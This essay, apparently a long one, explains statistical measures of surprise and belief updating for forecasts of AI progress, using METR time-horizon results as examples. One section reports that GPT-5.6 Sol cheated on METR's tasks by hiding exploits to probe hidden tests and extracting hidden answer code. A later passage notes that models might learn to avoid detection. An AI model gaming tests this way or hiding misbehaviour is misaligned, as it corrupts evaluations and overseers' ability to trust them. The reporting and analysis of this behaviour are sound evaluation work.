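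The distance also depends on the scale. Moving a milestone from 20 years away to 18 is the same change in years as moving it from 4 to 2, but on a log scale the second change is much larger. Mikhaeil and Green suggest dividing by the prior standard deviation, so that removing all uncertainty without moving the mean gives a distance of 1. In timeline forecasts, many people also give some probability to "never". Any change in that probability makes the distance infinite unless the forecaster sets a cut-off date, and the choice of date then affects the result.

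### Changes in the next forecast

Postdictive surprise, which Kolossa and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the KL divergence between the old and new forecasts of the next observation. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the old forecast first in the divergence. The measure suits people who care more about what will happen next than about hypotheses.

After the score of 83%, the first forecaster's belief in fast progress is 75%. If the next model's score depends on the pace of progress in the same way, the forecast for the four bands changes from 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% to 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The postdictive surprise is 0.30 bits, compared with 0.79 bits for the change in beliefs about progress. The second forecaster's forecast for the top band rises only from 15% to 15.2%, and the postdictive surprise is about 0.00003 bits.

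Postdictive surprise is never larger than the corresponding divergence between beliefs, because noise makes the predictions of different hypotheses overlap. It suits forecasters who want to measure a change that later results can test. However, it depends on which observation comes next. For example, a result could greatly change someone's view of whether AI systems are safe without changing their forecast of the next mathematics score.

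### Correcting for confidence

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016) argue in *Balancing New Against Old Information* that people are surprised only if they were committed to some expectation. They define confidence-corrected surprise as the KL divergence from the person's prior to the posterior of a naive observer, who saw the same result but started with equal belief in every hypothesis.

In their example, colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One colleague gives the first candidate about 75% and the second about 25%. Another has no idea and gives all four 25% each. Suppose there is one hypothesis for each candidate, under which that candidate has a 97% chance and the others 1% each. If the second candidate gets the job, both colleagues have a surprisal of 2 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 1.8 bits. But the confidence-corrected surprise is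 4.2 bits for the colleague who favored the first candidate and 3.0 bits for the one who had no idea.

Faraji and colleagues point out that this measure is quick to compute because it doesn't require the person's own posterior. For the same reason, it doesn't strictly measure a change of belief. If news were equally probable under all four hypotheses, neither colleague would update, but the committed one would still score 1.2 bits. The measure also depends on how people describe the hypotheses, since equal belief in every growth rate, for instance, isn't the same as equal belief in every doubling time.

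### Value of information

A rise in the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% has a Bayesian surprise of 0.02 bits, the same as a rise from 50% to a little over 58%. In log-odds, the first change is 3.3 bits and the second is 0.5 bits. A government cannot tell from either measure whether to do anything differently.

Suppose the government can spend $5 million on a precaution that would prevent a loss of $1 billion. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.5%, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% changes the government's decision. At 1% the expected loss is $10 million, and buying the precaution leaves the government $5 million better off on average. The rise from 50% to 58% is worth nothing, because the government would buy the precaution at either probability.

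*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) defines the value of a piece of news as the expected payoff of the action that is best under the new beliefs minus that of the action that was best under the old ones, with both calculated from the new beliefs. If someone switches actions at a probability of 50%, moving from 49% to 90% is worth a great deal, but moving from 51% to 90% is worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) adds that when there are only finitely many worthwhile actions, news that barely moves a belief is worthless unless the belief was already at a switching point.

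People usually follow forecasts to make decisions, and this measure gives the result in units they care about. However, its value depends on the decision-maker's stakes, so it isn't a property of the result alone. If the precaution cost another government $20 million, the threshold would be 2% and the same news would be worth nothing. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves that one decision problem gives every source of information a higher value than a second problem does only if it consists of the second problem plus an independent one. Good argued that weight of evidence should depend only on probabilities, and that people should consider costs and benefits afterwards, before they act. This approach is better for a published assessment because readers with different stakes can all use the same probabilities.

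The two approaches overlap, because Bayesian surprise is the value of news to someone graded by the logarithmic score. But Frankel and Kamenica prove that no true distance between beliefs is the value of news in any decision problem, which excludes total variation and Wasserstein distance. Total variation fails because its average sum depends on the order in which the news arrives. Suppose someone at 50% gets a hint that moves them to 25% or 75%, and then the full answer. The total variations of the two steps add up to 0.625 on average. If the full answer comes first, they add up to 0.5, because the hint then changes nothing. With KL divergence, the sum averages 1 bit in either order.

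Forecasting researchers also use "value of information" for the expected KL divergence, which involves no stakes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used it to find questions whose answers would change forecasters' probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Someone who starts at one in a million can expect to learn very little by this measure, so the paper divides it by the largest value possible for that person, which is the entropy of their initial belief. For eight superforecasters, the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, scored 6.3% of the maximum, and the best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. These percentages are only suitable for averages over a question's possible answers, because a single answer can exceed the maximum. The rise from 0.1% to 1% is 0.020 bits, while the maximum average for someone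 at 0.1% is 0.011 bits.

| Measure | Question answered | Inputs | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | How strongly does the result favour one hypothesis over another? | Probability of the result under each | Needs a named rival |
| KL, posterior to prior | How much did beliefs change overall? | Prior and posterior | Hides the collapse of unlikely hypotheses |
| KL, prior to posterior | Has the result nearly eliminated something once believed? | Prior and posterior | Can be infinite |
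| Total variation | How many percentage points moved? | Prior and posterior | Ignores ratios between small probabilities |
| Jensen-Shannon | How distinguishable are the old and new beliefs? | Prior and posterior | Barely registers rare hypotheses |
| Wasserstein | How far did the forecast move, for example in years? | Prior and posterior on a numerical scale | Depends on the scale; "never" breaks it |
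| Postdictive surprise | How much did the next forecast change? | Old and new forecasts | Depends on what comes next |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | How much does the result conflict with a firm opinion? | Prior and likelihoods | Can be positive when no belief changes |
| Value of information | How much better is the new decision? | Prior, posterior, actions and payoffs | Differs between decision-makers |

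## Why a very surprising result can justify only a small update

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule exactly can see a benchmark score that looked very unlikely and still barely change their view of AI progress. This is because surprisal has two parts, and only one measures a change of belief.

### The two parts of surprisal

Bayes' rule is p(θ|x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(x). Rearranging it puts the probability of the result on its own:

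1 / p(x) = [p(θ|x) / p(θ)] × [1 / p(x|θ)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ p(x) = log₂ [p(θ|x) / p(θ)] − log₂ p(x|θ)

The left side is the surprisal, which doesn't depend on the hypothesis θ, so the right side must have the same total for every θ. The first forecaster in the opening section gave fast progress a 25% probability and then saw a score of 83%. The two terms add up to 1.585 + 1.152 = 2.737 bits for fast progress and −1.585 + 4.322 = 2.737 bits for slow progress.

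The last step is to average both sides over the posterior. The left side stays the same, and the first term on the right becomes the Bayesian surprise:

surprisal = D(posterior‖prior) + posterior average of −log₂ p(x|θ)

The last term, the residual, is how improbable the result still is under the hypotheses the forecaster now believes. The first forecaster's 2.7 bits of surprisal are 0.8 bits of updating and 1.9 bits of residual. The second forecaster, who had a low opinion of the benchmark, also has 2.7 bits of surprisal, but only 0.01 bits are updating and the rest is residual.

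Linguists use this equation to study reading. Vigly, in *The Cost of Information*, credits it to work by Roger Levy in 2005 and illustrates it with a typing error. Someone reads "I love the quaint English" and expects "countryside" with probability 3/4 and "language" with probability 1/4. The next word is "langauge". If a writer who means "language" makes this slip one time in eight, and a writer who means "countryside" never does, the typo had a probability of 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is a surprisal of 5 bits. The reader becomes certain that the writer means "language", an update of 2 bits. The other 3 bits come from the misspelling, which is unlikely even when the reader knows the intended word.

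*When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process* (Vigly, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's reading speed depends on how much they update or on surprisal. Participants read sentences one word at a time, and the target word was either expected or unexpected, with or without a typo. Typos had high surprisal under language models in both expected and unexpected words, but they slowed people relatively little in expected words. This suggests that readers' effort depends more on how much they have to update than on how improbable the letters were. The experiment used hand-made sentences and measured how people read, so it doesn't show how a forecaster should update, which follows from Bayes' rule.

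Cosmologists rearrange the equation to solve for the logarithm of p(x). In *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification*, Hergt, Henrot-Versillé and colleagues (2026) write it as the average fit to the data minus the KL divergence, which they call an Occam penalty. If two theories end up fitting the data equally well, the data were less probable beforehand under the theory whose parameters had to move further. A parameter that the data don't constrain adds no penalty.

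### Equal surprisal, unequal updates

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to fast progress and 50% to slow, and then sees a result they had given a 1.5% probability. Its surprisal is 6.06 bits. The table shows three ways the two hypotheses could combine to give that 1.5%.

| Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Belief in fast afterwards | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
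| 1.5% | 1.5% | 50% | 0 | 6.06 |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 0.08 | 5.98 |
| 3% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 5.06 |

When the result has a probability of 2% under fast progress and 1% under slow progress, it is only twice as likely under fast progress, so the forecaster's probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 67%. When the probabilities are 3% and 0%, the result rules out slow progress, and the update is 1 bit, the maximum for someone who starts at 50/50 between two hypotheses. More than 5 of the 6 bits of surprisal are still residual, because the result was unlikely under fast progress too.

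In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Suppose an observer gave each group a 50% chance of having the better forecast. For this observer, the gold medal had a probability of 5.45% and a surprisal of 4.2 bits. Afterwards, the observer's trust in the experts rises from 50% to 79%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.26 bits. Nearly all the surprisal is residual because both groups thought the result unlikely.

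### Gain in the normal model

For quantities such as time horizons, the size of the update depends on the gain, K. Suppose the forecaster's belief about the underlying trend is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ₀, and the result equals the trend plus normal noise with standard deviation τ. The forecast's variance is σ₀² + τ², and the gain is the share that comes from ignorance about the trend:

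K = σ₀² / (σ₀² + τ²)

Bayes' rule moves the best estimate of the trend by a fraction K of the miss. The miss is z forecast standard deviations, and one prior standard deviation is √K forecast standard deviations, so the estimate moves by

√K × z prior standard deviations

The variance of the belief shrinks by a factor of 1 − K. Putting both changes into the earlier formula for the Bayesian surprise between normal distributions gives, in nats,

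D = ½ [K z² − K − ln(1 − K)]

The table applies this to a result three standard deviations above the forecast.

| Gain K | Shift in the estimate (prior standard deviations) | New standard deviation ÷ old | Bayesian surprise (nats) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 0.32 | 4.75 | 6.85 |

If three forecasters with these gains had published the same curve, their Bayesian surprise would still differ by a factor of about 100.

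The formula also gives how far a result must be from the centre to produce an update of a given size. For a Bayesian surprise of 1 bit, the result must be 3.7 standard deviations away when the gain is 0.1, and 11.8 when the gain is 0.01. When the gain is 0.9, even a result exactly at the centre gives slightly more than 1 bit.

### The argument and four causes

The general argument has four premises:

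1. The forecast gave the result a low probability.
2. That probability is the average of the result's probabilities under the separate hypotheses, weighted by the prior.
3. The average can be low because the result was unlikely under every hypothesis that the forecaster took seriously.
4. Bayes' rule changes beliefs according to the ratios between those probabilities and the prior, whatever their absolute size.

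A low forecast probability therefore doesn't by itself require a large change of belief. This assumes that the result is correct and that the forecaster has listed the right hypotheses, which may not be true, as discussed in the next section. Even if both assumptions hold, the update isn't necessarily small. Whether it is small after a particular release depends on four things, which call for different responses.

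Measurement noise is the most familiar reason. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings if the error is normal on a log scale. Suppose there is no other noise, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the underlying horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The gain, which is the fraction of the forecast error in doublings that carries into the updated estimate, is then about 0.22. A result two standard deviations above the forecast would be 4.3 times the predicted horizon, but it would raise the forecaster's estimate of the underlying horizon by only about 40%. A more precise measurement would allow a larger update.

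Two hypotheses can also predict a result about equally well even with little noise. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves to METR's measurements. The curves are similar over past dates and predict held-out data about equally well, but they diverge strongly in the future. A new result far above all the curves would be very surprising but might not favour any of them. Measuring the same model more precisely wouldn't help much. The forecaster has to wait until the curves diverge or find another quantity on which they already differ.

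A firm prior can also keep the update small, even when the evidence is strong. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a probability of 0.1%, and a result has a 50% probability if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow. The result has a surprisal of 6.6 bits and a likelihood ratio of 50, which is 5.6 bits of evidence for fast progress. Yet the forecaster's probability of fast progress rises only to 4.8%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.20 bits.

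If a second, independent result has the same probability under each hypothesis as the first, belief in fast progress rises from 4.8% to 71%. The second result's surprisal is lower, at 4.9 bits, because the forecaster already thinks fast progress more likely. But its Bayesian surprise is 2.3 bits, more than ten times that of the first. Someone looking only at surprisal would think the first result mattered more. The weight of evidence is 5.6 bits for each result, which shows that the first update was small because the prior was low. If the cause had been noise or hypotheses that make similar predictions, the weight of evidence would have been small too.

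Finally, surprisal can be high because the outcomes are finely divided. The first forecaster's top band runs from 80% to 100%. If we split it into 20 bands of one percentage point, and divide each hypothesis's probability for the top band equally among them, the surprisal of the score rises by 4.3 bits, from 2.7 to 7.1. The Bayesian surprise remains 0.79 bits, because the exact score within the top band gives no information about the pace of progress. Ordinary bridge hands and the frames of television snow are extreme cases of this.

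### How large an update can be

The equation also limits the update from above. For results with ordinary probabilities, −log₂ p(x|θ) is never negative, because no probability exceeds 1. The residual is therefore zero or more, and

D(posterior‖prior) ≤ surprisal

A result with a forecast probability of 50% can produce at most 1 bit of Bayesian surprise, and one with a forecast probability of 90% can produce at most 0.15 bits. So only a surprising result can produce a large update, measured this way, though it may produce a small one.

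Surprisal and Bayesian surprise are equal when every hypothesis that survives had made the result certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1.5% chance that a company has a secret new training method, and a particular score is certain with the method and impossible without it. If the score occurs, both measures are 6.06 bits. They are also equal if the forecaster's beliefs include beliefs about the result itself. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, explain that Levy originally argued this way for language by including the coming words in the reader's beliefs. Learning a word then changes those beliefs by exactly the word's surprisal.

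The forecast probability p(x) also limits how much any one hypothesis can gain. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p(x|θ)/p(x), and p(x|θ) is at most 1, so the posterior is at most the prior divided by p(x). A result with a forecast probability of 50% can at most double the probability of any hypothesis. This also limits the total variation, the number of percentage points that move between hypotheses, to at most 1 − p(x). A result with a forecast probability of 90% can move at most 10 percentage points between hypotheses.

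The bound on Bayesian surprise doesn't hold for the reverse divergence, from prior to posterior. The reverse divergence weights each hypothesis by its prior probability, so a hypothesis that the result has almost ruled out can contribute an arbitrarily large amount. In the earlier example of stalled progress, the reverse divergence is 0.085 bits, which is more than the surprisal of 0.03 bits. In the example where the result has a probability of 3% under fast progress and 0% under slow progress, the surprisal is 6.06 bits and the reverse divergence is infinite.

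The bound can also fail when a probability density is used instead of a probability. A density can exceed 1, which makes −log₂ p(x|θ) negative, so the residual can be negative too. For example, a forecast of the year in which AI reaches some milestone might have a standard deviation of one year, a gain of 0.9 and a result three standard deviations from the centre. The Bayesian surprise is then 4.75 nats whether we measure time in years or decades. The surprisal calculated from the density is 5.4 nats in years but 3.1 nats in decades, which is less than the Bayesian surprise.

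Rounding the result to bands of a stated width makes the bound hold again, as long as the forecaster also updates on the rounded result. Rounding discards the information that made the update so large. Without rounding, a measurement with almost no noise would determine the trend to many decimal places, and each extra decimal place would add about 3.3 bits of Bayesian surprise, even if the result was exactly what the forecaster expected.

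### A calibrated forecaster has already allowed for noise

One objection is that noise can't justify a small update if the forecast already included it. A careful forecaster makes the curve wide enough to cover all the usual scatter. If the result is still three standard deviations away, the objection runs, the rest of the miss must come from being wrong about progress.

Calibration guarantees that results beyond three standard deviations are rare, about 1 in 370 for a normal forecast, but it doesn't show what causes them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a gain of 0.1 or 0.9. With a gain of 0.1, nine-tenths of the forecast's variance is noise, so most large misses come mainly from noise. After a miss of three standard deviations, the best estimate is that 0.3 came from the trend and 2.7 from noise. With a gain of 0.9, the best estimate is 2.7 from the trend and 0.3 from noise.

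*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) describes the same ambiguity in machine learning. A neural network predicts whether a random person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and assigns each answer a probability of 50%. People may be evenly divided, or they may all give the same answer and the network hasn't had enough training to predict which. The prediction for one person is the same in both cases, but the joint prediction for two people looking at the same drawing differs. If people are divided, each of the four combinations of answers has a probability of 25%. If everyone agrees, rabbit twice and duck twice each have a probability of 50%, and the mixed answers have zero.

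Forecasters can reveal their gain in the same way, by predicting two results together. If two models reflect the same underlying trend and their noise is independent, the correlation between their results in the forecast equals the gain, K. A survey organiser could ask, "If the first model scores three standard deviations above your forecast, how much will you raise your forecast for the second?" Someone with a gain of 0.1 should answer 0.3 standard deviations, and someone with a gain of 0.9 should answer 2.7. If organisers collect these answers before the first release, forecasters can't later attribute a miss to noise.

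Osband and colleagues also prove that a system can have a nearly ideal log score on single predictions and still do no better than random guessing on some decisions that depend on several results. Nearly ideal joint predictions avoid this problem.

The objection is right that nobody should count the noise twice. A z-score already divides the miss by a standard deviation that includes noise. Someone who calculates a z-score of 3 and then treats it as 1 because the benchmark is noisy has chosen an arbitrary discount. The correct discount is to multiply the z-score by √K once.

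### Repeated surprises in one direction

Small surprises add up when the noise in each result is independent. One result slightly above the forecast may be noise, but ten in a row look like a pattern. If the results share the same noise, the surprises mostly don't add up.

Suppose a forecaster with a gain of 0.1 predicts ten results in January, and each turns out one forecast standard deviation too high. If the noise is independent, it partly cancels in the average of the ten results, and the gain of the average is

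K₁₀ = K / (K + (1 − K)/10) = 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53

The average is also more standard deviations from its forecast than any single result is. Its variance is 0.19 of a single result's variance, so its z-score is 1/√0.19 = 2.3. If the ten results were independent, the z-score would be √10, or 3.2. The actual z-score is lower because the forecaster's uncertainty about the trend affects all ten results and doesn't average out.

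| Results, each with z = 1 | Equivalent number with independent noise | Shift in the estimate (prior standard deviations) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Ten, noise independent | 10 | 1.66 | 2.16 |
| Ten, half the noise variance shared | 1.8 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Ten, all the noise shared | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Ten mild surprises justify a much larger update than one if their noise is independent, but the other nine add nothing if the noise is entirely shared. If only half the noise variance is shared, even an unlimited number of results provides only as much information as two independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for sources with correlated errors and found that the limits tend to be "remarkably low".

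AI results share noise in several ways. Ten benchmark scores from one release all reflect whatever was unusual about that model, and results from different models can depend on the same method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Before the correction, a forecaster could have seen several recent models slightly exceed the forecast and concluded that progress was faster, when part of the excess came from that one mistake.

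Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks, but that figure does not measure how much noise they share. Two benchmarks can agree because newer models are better at everything, which is what a forecaster wants to measure. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering many years of models will show high correlations for this reason. The table depends on the correlation between the errors that would remain if the forecaster knew the true pace of progress. Four benchmarks rising together because of a general speed-up are strong evidence of it, but they can also rise together because test questions leaked into every model's training data, which is no evidence of a speed-up.

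The total shift also depends on whether the forecaster updates between results. The table compares all ten results with the January forecast. If the forecaster instead updates after each result, the noise is independent, and each new result is still one standard deviation above the latest forecast, the results must be rising. The total shift is then 2.2 prior standard deviations instead of 1.7, and the overall Bayesian surprise is 3.8 bits.

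Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict such a run in advance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point about people who think the risk from AI is low but grow more worried with each release. How unlikely a run is depends on which forecasts people compare the results with. If a forecaster is calibrated and updates correctly after every result, each new result has an even chance of being above the latest median, whatever happened before, so the probability of ten in a row above it is 1 in 1,024. Ten in a row above the January median are more likely, because one wrong belief about the trend can make that median too low for all ten. With a gain of 0.1 and independent noise, the probability is about 1 in 150, and if the noise is entirely shared, it is 1 in 2. A year of results above a January forecast is therefore much weaker evidence of poor calibration than a year of results above forecasts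 that the forecaster kept revising.

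## When a surprising result casts doubt on the measurement or the model

The formulas for the size of an update assume that the reported number is right and that the forecaster's list of hypotheses includes the true one. An extreme result is a reason to question both assumptions. A forecaster who doubts the number should make a smaller update than the formulas give, while one who suspects that the true hypothesis is missing from the list should often make a larger one.

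### Readings that are sometimes faulty

In the normal model, the estimate moves by a fixed share of the gap between the forecast and the measurement. This no longer holds if some measurements are nearly worthless. Suppose a forecaster's belief about some quantity is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Measurements usually have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, but 5% are faulty and have noise with a standard deviation of 5.

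The forecaster should move the estimate 80% of the way to the reading if the measurement is sound, but only 4% of the way if it is faulty. The new estimate is the average of these two results, weighted by the probability of each case given the reading. A reading of 5 is about 3,000 times as probable from a faulty measurement as from a sound one, so it raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 99.4%.

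| Reading | Surprisal above that of a reading of 0 (bits) | Probability of a fault | Estimate if faults were impossible | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5% | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 26% | 2.4 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 84% | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 99.4% | 4.0 | 0.22 |

A reading of 5 has almost 5 bits more surprisal than a reading of 2, but it moves the estimate only to 0.22, while a reading of 2 moves it to 1.52. The Bayesian surprise falls from 2.1 bits to 0.05 bits. The pattern holds even when faults are rare. If only one reading in a thousand were faulty, a reading of 4 would move the estimate to 2.9 and a reading of 5 would move it to 1.1.

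Readings of 3 or 4 are hard to interpret. After a reading of 4, there is a 16% chance that the quantity is near 3.2 and an 84% chance that the reading carries almost no information about it. The standard deviation of the forecaster's belief rises from 1 to 1.45, so the forecaster is less certain than before the measurement. *Reconciliating Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) describes this as a grey zone and praises the best robust methods for gradually reducing an observation's influence as it moves away from the rest.

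Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 studied what happens to an estimate as a reading moves further and further from the prior. O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi reviewed the later work in 2012 under the name "resolution of conflict". The outcome depends on which distribution has the heavier tails. With a normal prior and very heavy-tailed noise, the estimate eventually returns to the prior. With a heavy-tailed prior and normal noise, the estimate follows the reading and the prior loses its influence. If both are normal, the estimate is always a compromise between the prior and the reading, however far apart they are.

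The forecaster has to choose the probability of a fault before seeing the result. Otherwise it's easy to call any unwelcome number an outlier.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest figure METR had published at that point. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR had too few long tasks to rule out a horizon at the top of that interval, but one above 20 hours seemed unlikely to it, given its experience with the model and the model's scores on other benchmarks.

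Some readers doubted the central figure too. One used the improvement between two versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model to estimate when Opus should have reached each of its scores. Opus 4.5 was about a week behind schedule on SWE-bench and 1.3 months ahead on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Its 80% time horizon was a month behind, but its 50% time horizon was 4.5 months ahead. If the other evidence was right, the 50% horizon should have been roughly 200 to 226 minutes instead of 289. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the model a strong index score of 152, but not a great leap, since it ranked second among the 148 models tracked at its release, one point behind a Google model released six days earlier.

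Another objection was that METR fits a curve that assumes success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, but Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours and about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours.

The gap between 289 minutes and the readers' figure is 0.35 to 0.53 doublings. METR's interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, so the reading was about half a standard deviation too high, which ordinary noise is enough to explain. The other benchmarks were a good reason to lower the estimate a little, but the gap was little reason to suspect a fault.

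METR later re-estimated the horizon with a larger set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, gives 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4. It gives 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 6.4 and 5.7 hours for two models from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. An error confined to Opus 4.5 would probably not have produced similar figures for three models from two other companies.

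These later results are weaker evidence about whether the tasks themselves are faulty. The reader who had compared the benchmarks also expected a high 50% horizon for GPT-5.2, because of the mix of tasks in METR's suite. A high figure was therefore likely whether or not the suite was sound, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The larger suite is better evidence because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the old one. It barely changed the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon, which had looked normal, rose from 27 minutes to about 49.

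### GPT-5.6 Sol and the number METR would not defend

METR (2026) reported a much clearer failure of measurement in June. It detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test or breaking a task's rules instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

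| How METR scores the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

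Under the normal model, the middle figure should count for little. Its interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 doublings. A forecaster who expected 12 hours, with half a doubling of uncertainty about the true horizon, should raise the estimate to just under 13 hours after a reading of 71 hours. The 11.3-hour figure has a much narrower interval, which doesn't include the uncertainty about the scoring rule. That figure may well be too low, because the AI model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

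METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. This is the outlier calculation done by judgement, in which the estimate returns to roughly where it was once a reading is probably faulty. The weakness is that, of these two sources, only the benchmark scores could reveal a real break in the trend, provided the model had not cheated on those benchmarks as well. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

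The chance of a fault also varies with the result. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Very long time horizons depend on success on those tasks, so a reading of 50 hours deserves more suspicion than one of 50 minutes. Faults can lower scores too, and METR checks for cheating, spurious failures and models that ran out of their token budget. An evaluator who re-examined only the high scores would bias the published figures downwards.

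Runs that are poor evidence of a model's ability can still reveal a lot about its conduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared incidents of overt misbehaviour, since this suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and a skilled deceiver are both likely to have a clean record, so the record alone is only weak evidence of which one a model is.

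### The same forecast, the opposite response

Suppose a second forecaster trusts the measurements completely but doubts the prior. This forecaster sees a 95% chance that the quantity follows the usual normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a 5% chance that something has changed and the standard deviation is 5.07. The second forecaster's predictions are identical to those of the first, who worried about faulty readings. After a reading of 5, however, the second forecaster estimates the quantity at 4.95, while the first estimates it at 0.22.

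The published curve can have heavy tails because of doubt about the measurement or doubt about the world. The curve doesn't show which, and surprisal and the z-score are the same in both cases.

A third forecaster might have both doubts, at 5% each. After a reading of 5, this person gives 49% to a faulty reading and 49% to a changed world, with the rest divided between both and neither. The average estimate is 2.6, which is unlikely under either explanation. It would be better to report the two possibilities separately.

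A second reading would usually be enough to decide between a changed world and a fault. Another 5 would favour the changed world by about 200 to 1, and a 0 would favour the fault by about 140 to 1. These ratios assume that faults affect each reading independently. Rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks would not meet that assumption, because the model could cheat in the same way again.

### Checking a forecast without a rival

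The second forecaster had allowed for the possibility that the world had changed, but often the true explanation isn't among the hypotheses a forecaster has listed. Suppose a forecaster considers three rates of progress, and a result has a probability of 0.01% under each. The surprisal is 13.3 bits. But Bayes' rule can only move probability among the listed hypotheses, and this result favors none of them, so the three rates keep their prior probabilities and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

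In 1980, the statistician George Box proposed a check for this, the prior predictive check, which measures how unusual the actual result is within the forecast distribution. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, break such checks into three choices: a statistic to calculate from the data, a distribution to compare it with, and a measure of the conflict between them.

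They use two measures of conflict. One is the tail probability, or p-value. The other, relative predictive surprise, divides the forecast's density at the result by its highest density anywhere:

RPS = p(x) / max p

For a normal forecast, a result three standard deviations from the centre has a two-sided p-value of 0.0027 and an RPS of 0.011. Both measures compare the result with the other possible results, so neither flags any result as surprising if the forecast gave every outcome the same probability.

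Box's approach also suggests defining the p-value as the probability of a result whose density is no higher than that of the actual result. This helps with the two-peaked forecast from the section on z-scores, where a result exactly between the peaks has a z-score of zero but a p-value of about 1 in 15,000.

An old objection is that a low probability doesn't refute a model unless a rival model explains the result better. If a result has a probability of one in a million under the forecaster's model and one in a billion under every alternative, it supports the forecaster's model. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Lecture 9*, agree that nobody can reject a model without an alternative, and they recommend comparing models whenever believable alternatives exist. They defend checking a model against the data as a way to decide whether to look for alternatives, because building rival models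 is hard work that the forecaster can skip if the data look as they should.

This defence depends on the costs of the two possible errors. A false alarm costs some unnecessary work, at the end of which the forecaster may keep the original model. Missing a badly wrong model is much worse. That is why Bayarri and colleagues accept p-values here despite warning that they exaggerate the evidence. They also give a correction for p-values below about 0.37:

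B = −e p ln p

B is roughly the odds in favour of the model against an unspecified alternative. A p-value of 0.05 gives a B of 0.41, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 against the model. A result with that p-value has an S-value of 4.3 bits, but it provides only about 1.3 bits of evidence against the model, even when the calculation favours the alternative.

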